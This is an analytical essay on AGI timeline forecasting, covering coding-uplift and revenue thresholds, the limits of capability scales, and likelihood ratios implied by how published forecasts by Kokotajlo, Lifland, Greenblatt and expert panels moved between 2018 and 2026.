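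METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concludes that the AI Futures Model's results hold up fairly well when the model is simplified. The main remaining uncertainties are how fast algorithms are improving and how the share of real tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute. Uncertainty about that dependence is another form of the uncertainty about the threshold for AGI.

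### Research uplift and revenue

In 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its model because nobody could say what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how steeply the trend would curve. The revision kept time horizons but added coding uplift and revenue as other ways to set the threshold.

Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means AI makes no difference. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift would be 2 in mid-2026, that uplift minus one would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would arrive when uplift reached 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

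With uplift as the measure, a mistake about the threshold changes the forecast relatively little. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 32, the wait rises from 21 months to 25. On METR's scale, by contrast, the threshold could be anywhere from a one-month horizon to an eight-year one, a range of 6.6 doublings, or about 2.4 years at the recent pace.

But uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. With the same threshold and doubling time, an uplift of 1.2 implies reaching the threshold in 33 months, and an uplift of 4 implies 13. The method therefore replaces an uncertain threshold with an uncertain starting point. This is still an improvement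 because better experiments can measure today's uplift, while no experiment today can show what horizon an Automated Coder will have.

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it relies on a guess about what that revenue would be when the company had just automated coding. At the revision's pace of 15 points a year, a tenfold error in that guess moves the date by about a year. Revenue is easy to observe and depends on customers finding the systems useful. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers instead of training models, neither of which measures capability.

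AI Futures Project combines the three methods in one forecast and gives the most weight to uplift. The methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same answer, which made him more confident. Their agreement gives the forecast some support, but he chose the inputs to all three, and all three use the same model of how AI speeds up research.

### Whether the scale contains AGI's threshold

All these calculations assume that an AI that scores high enough on the scale will be AGI. But AI could keep scoring higher on programming tasks or test questions while remaining unable to do much of what people do. METR describes its tasks as self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and aims that no program can score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the quality of the whole result. The human times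 come from people new to each project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do what someone who knows the project well does in eight hours.

Test scores have similar problems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) finds that benchmarks often test abilities their designers did not intend, and cites another analysis that found unclear links between questions and the abilities they are meant to measure. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their scale leaves out speed and price, and that its tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Davidson's definition of AGI includes price, so an AI could reach the required level on this scale and still be too expensive to qualify.

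The definition also requires AI to match people at virtually every cognitive task, so its weakest abilities matter more than its average. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. Because abilities can be this uneven, forecasters can't tell from a single number when the last important weakness will disappear.

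Defenders of these scales can reply that one number predicts performance well. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability estimate explained on average 81% of the variation in results. METR also found similar exponential growth in fields outside software, though at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in the slowest field is a thousandth of its horizon in software, that field is about ten doublings behind, a delay of 3.6 or 5.4 years depending on which of METR's two doubling times is used. On this view, the threshold is still on the scale, though higher than software alone would suggest.

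This reply works only for fields where someone has measured a trend. People build tests for work that is easy to score, and reinforcement learning works best on such work, so AI may be improving unusually fast in the measured fields. Both scales are least reliable near the top, where the threshold should be. METR has few very long tasks, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them.

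*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argues against using METR's trend to forecast AGI. It says the choice of tasks determines the slope, since chess and Go programs could already handle long tasks and would flatten the line if METR included them. An AGI should also be able to invent important new ideas, which might take a person anywhere from a month to the length of a doctorate. Forecasters who expect AI coding assistants to bend the trend upward assume that quick engineering experiments are enough to reach AGI, which is the point in dispute.

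The argument about new ideas is less pessimistic than it looks. It puts the threshold between 3.4 and 9 doublings above Mythos Preview's horizon, with the upper end set by the roughly 8,000 hours a doctorate takes. At METR's two doubling times, AI would cross the threshold between 1.2 and 4.8 years after its horizon reached 16 hours. In a reply about coding assistants, a commenter said that most AI research consists of tasks that take less than a month, so systems that can't yet invent important ideas could still speed up the people who do. The original writer countered that any such effect should already show in METR's trend. Recent growth in uplift weakens that objection, since an effect that was negligible in 2024 could be large by 2027.

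The same post gave original discoveries by AI as the main evidence that would change its writer's mind. AI has since made such discoveries in mathematics, and according to a 2026 note at the top of the post, the post seems to have been wrong. The discoveries are good evidence that the threshold for original work is on the scale, at least in a field where a computer can check the answer. They are much weaker evidence about running a company or raising a child, two of the tasks that Davidson, in 2021, thought AI was far from mastering. If the discoveries lead a forecaster to raise the probability that AGI is within ten doublings from 20% to 50%, the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 22% to 51%. Changing the doubling time from seven months to four would not change that figure.

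## How far published forecasts have moved on evidence of progress

A likelihood ratio chosen by judgement is hard to check, but several forecasters have published probabilities for the same event on different dates and explained why they changed them. Each pair of probabilities shows how strong the forecaster took the evidence to be.

### Recovering a ratio from two forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability P₀ that AGI will arrive by some date, and later gives P₁ for the same date. AGI has not arrived in between, and the first forecast had put a chance a on its arriving in that interval. Removing that part leaves odds of

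(P₀ − a)/(1 − P₀).

The forecaster should have reached these odds from non-arrival alone. Dividing the new odds, P₁/(1 − P₁), by the odds expected from non-arrival gives the implied likelihood ratio of everything else that changed the forecast.

The baseline rule is a useful test of the formula because it ignores progress, so the ratio should be exactly 1. At the end of 2020, the rule gave AGI a 4.2% chance of arriving by 2036, including a 1.6% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. At the end of 2026, it gave AGI by 2036 a 2.6% chance. The formula does give a ratio of 1 for these forecasts. Dividing the two odds without the correction gives 0.61, which would wrongly suggest evidence against AGI.

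"Everything else" includes more than new evidence about AI, since the forecaster may have rebuilt a model, fixed an error in it, or changed their definition of AGI. Forecasts can also change well after the evidence for the change appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that many people who shortened their forecasts in November 2026 were making updates they should have made months earlier. In such cases, the implied ratio overstates the strength of the latest report because it includes the effect of older evidence.

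Many forecasters publish only a median, the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance. Two medians show whether a forecast moved earlier or later, but calculating a ratio from them requires an assumption about the rest of the distribution.

### Three updates before 2023

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the past forecasts of two of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and by early 2020 he gave 40%, which raised his odds by a factor of about 1.6. Later in 2020, he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030. This forecast isn't directly comparable with the earlier two, because the point at which people lose control of the future could come before or after AGI arrives.

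Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors put the median for transformative AI at about 2050. Two years later she moved the median to about 2040 and gave a 60% chance of arrival by 2050, which multiplied the odds for that date by 1.5. Some of the change came from continued progress in deep learning. But she had also started to picture a lower threshold for transformative AI, which a system could meet by automating AI research, so the evidence of progress alone accounts for a factor of less than 1.5.

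Lifland has given forecasts for 2036, the date used for the baseline figure. In 2021 his view was close to a published forecast of "more than 10%" by that year. In July 2022 he gave about 20%, because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. If he started from 10%, his odds rose by a factor of about 2.3.

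### An update towards later dates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, became less confident of early AGI in 2025, although AI progress that year was faster than its historical average. He explains in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the length of the tasks AI could complete on METR's tests had been doubling about every 135 days that year, against 210 days historically. But at the start of the year he had thought that much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might produce a sudden jump, perhaps to eight-hour tasks by the time of GPT-5, and this did not happen.

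His forecast was for AI that could fully automate AI research. He lowered its probability by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The implied ratios of new to old odds are 0.53 and 0.82. He didn't publish the probability he had given to arrival during 2025, but if it was 2%, adjusting for non-arrival that year raises the ratios only to 0.58 and 0.85.

Splitting the forecast into periods shows more than either ratio.

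| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | After GPT-5 | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

The probability assigned to the early 2030s rose slightly more, in proportion, than that for later years. This fits Greenblatt's comment that steady, fairly fast progress made him more willing to extrapolate METR's trend, even though the missing jump mattered more to him overall.

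He also explained how he reached the 15%. He gave a 25% chance that by the start of 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a month, which would require the length of tasks it can complete at that rate to double every 96 days. He expected that automating research engineering would then take about two years, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months.

He later revised his view in the other direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's if the results are easy and cheap to check. He had expected a factor of four, so AI was more than two doublings ahead of his expectations on such tasks, and he now expected faster progress that year.

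### The AI Futures Project's changes in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later. Lifland's moved from 2031 in April 2025 to January 2035. Both cited reasons that had little to do with any new AI system. Lifland added two years to the median in July 2025, after corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and two more in November because of early results from the group's next forecasting model.

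Kokotajlo and Lifland then reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. New models had continued METR's faster trend, and METR had revised its test, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year. At four months per doubling, that second change brings his forecast forward by about six months, more than a third of his total shift. The change was his judgement about where the threshold lies, which measurements of task lengths could not have supplied.

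In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift and revenue to the model, and the forecasts became only slightly earlier. They also decided to assume in their forecasts from then on that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for government restrictions would report an earlier date after this change, even without new evidence.

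The largest change came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it was likely to arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their version of AGI, would arrive before 2028.

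The January medians allow a rough estimate of the ratio for AGI by the end of 2027. If each forecaster's hazard rate was constant from the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median implied a 24% chance of AGI by then and Lifland's implied 14%. Ten months without AGI should have lowered these to 15% and 8%. Reaching the November range from there requires a ratio of 3 to 11 for Kokotajlo and 6 to 20 for Lifland. A distribution with less probability in the first two years would give larger ratios. These ratios include the effects of all the year's changes, including the new assumption about feasible speed.

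The November update also applied Bayes' theorem directly. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those simulations was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the dates later, because the speed-up had grown faster than that in most of the remaining simulations. Unlike a constant-rate prior, this model assigns a probability to the observed progress, so nobody has to choose a ratio by hand. But the result depends on a small, unusual set of simulations. If the model was wrong about something else, filtering will favor the settings that best compensate for the mistake.

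*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes both the observation and its relevance. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. In the model Tadepalli uses, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast. At that level, AI would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be only slightly larger.

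The other objection would hold even if METR's estimate were exactly right. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this will quickly produce AI that can do everything else, since that may require data from outside AI research. METR's report has no evidence on that second step. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by some date rises from 30% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 3.5, while the chance that AGI follows by the same date stays at 40%. The chance of AGI then rises from 12% to 24%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.3.

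### What the panels expect

Individual forecasters who publish their updates tend to have strong views about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a broader group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Davidson's definition only requires AGI to match a person, but at no greater cost.

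The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The baseline rule gives 3.4% and 6.1% for the same dates, so the experts' odds are about 7 and 10 times as high. Those multiples reflect every reason the experts' forecasts differ from the baseline, including different starting points.

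The wording matters because the question is about what panelists will agree on. Someone could be sure that AGI will exist in 2040 and still expect the panel to argue about it until 2045. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error related to this kind of framing in an earlier survey, and the institute revised its report.

Comparing different panels is even riskier. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median probability that he would do so by 2050 was 20.5% among superforecasters and 45.5% among experts. Between these forecasts and LEAP's, the superforecasters' odds rose at least 2.6-fold, while the experts' fell by a fifth. Four years of rapid progress are unlikely to have made experts more doubtful. Only 12 to 15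 experts answered the 2022 question, and they were different people from the LEAP experts, answering a different question.

LEAP provides better evidence when it asks the same people the same question twice. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is one of the century (such as electricity), and 9 is one of the millennium (such as agriculture). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individual forecasts changed by one point or less, while 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one. These answers can't be converted into a ratio for AGI, but they suggest that nine months of evidence had a modest effect on most of the panel.

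### Ratios fixed before the evidence arrives

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens. If a forecaster states the chance of AGI both with and without some intermediate event, the likelihood ratio is known before anyone learns the outcome.

Possible intermediate events are easy to find. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says he would see it as strong evidence that AGI is close if shops run by AI became profitable and competed successfully with human managers. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 20% chance by 2028, and gives AGI by 2036 a 10% chance overall and a 30% chance if the shops succeed. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of

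(30/70) ÷ (10/90) = 3.9.

If the shops fail, the forecast has to drop to 5%, a ratio of 0.47, for the average to come out at 10%.

Even an incomplete set of forecasts limits the likelihood ratio. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance of reliable month-long tasks by the start of 2028 and a 15% chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029. If the first happens, his probability for the second can be at most 60% (15/25), so the likelihood ratio of the first as evidence for the second is at most 8.5.

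The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people who disagree about AI risk conditional questions to find near-term events that would change their minds. Answers to such questions don't necessarily show what causes what. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A bad economy afterwards is more likely if that party wins, even if its policies do no harm. This is a serious problem for choosing policies but not for updating on evidence, because a profitable AI-run shop can be a sign that AGI is approaching without helping to bring it about.

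Getting many conditional forecasts used to be slow and expensive. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions and can answer conditional ones on demand. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Like people, AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

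### Whether forecasters underestimated progress

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most were too low. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to reach three-hour tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and AI reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI solved one in 2026.

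Forecasts in other surveys had similar errors. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

The forecasting record is less one-sided outside benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027*, the most aggressive of the well-known scenarios, was too fast overall but too slow on revenue. It projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high.

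An error of several years about a benchmark need not mean an error of several years about AGI. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster expected AI to take five years to master tasks with checkable answers, and another 15 to master the messier work that fills most jobs, so that AGI would arrive in 2045. Suppose benchmarks then show that the first stage took only two years. If the second stage still takes 15 years, AGI arrives in 2042. If the second stage also goes 2.5 times as fast as expected, it takes six years and AGI arrives in 2033.

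Wiblin collected evidence on the second stage in July 2026. On GDPval, a set of well-specified professional tasks, AI graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files, the same model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. An AI-managed café in Stockholm spent all but $2,000 of its $18,000 within two months. AI was improving at messy work too, but Wiblin knew of no test that could show whether the gap between its performance on clean and messy tasks was growing or shrinking.

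Forecasters' AGI dates can also differ from one another by far more than their errors on benchmarks. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's review of 2025 predictions expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the median AGI date among LEAP's experts was around 2050. Moving the experts' date forward by about five years, the size of their error on LiveCodeBench Pro, would still leave most of that 20-year gap.

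### From the baseline to an even chance

Raising the baseline figure from 2.6% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of about 37. The last column of the table shows what the baseline would become if a forecaster applied each published update to it. The comparison is rough because the updates concern different events and dates.

| Forecaster and period | Event | Implied ratio | Baseline after the same ratio |
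|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 to early 2020 | Human-level AI by 2040 | 1.6 | 4% |
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | Transformative AI by 2050 | 1.5 | 4% |
| Lifland, 2021 to July 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | 2.3 | 6% |
| Greenblatt, during 2025 | AI research automated by start of 2029 | 0.53 | 1.4% |
| Greenblatt, during 2025 | AI research automated by start of 2033 | 0.82 | 2.2% |
| Lifland, 2021 to January 2026 | Transformative AI, later AGI, by 2036 | About 9 | 20% |
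| Kokotajlo, January to November 2026 | AGI by end of 2027 | 3 to 11 | 8–22% |
| Lifland, January to November 2026 | AGI by end of 2027 | 6 to 20 | 14–35% |

The sixth row covers the longest period and has the same target date as the baseline. Lifland went from about 10% in 2021 to a median of January 2035, which means at least a 50% chance by the end of 2036. A ratio of about 9 was enough to bring him to an even chance because he started from a higher probability. Under Davidson's rule, a 10% chance at the end of 2020 corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/80, well above the central 1/300.

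METR's report on Anthropic is unlikely to supply the whole factor of 37 by itself. Suppose a forecaster starting from the baseline had also given a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. To reach 50%, they would have to believe that, if AGI arrives by 2036, there was a 76% chance of seeing the speed-up this early. That seems high, since AGI could arrive in 2034 or 2035 without AI having done much to accelerate research in 2026. If they put that chance at 40%, the likelihood ratio is 13 and their forecast rises from the baseline to 26%.
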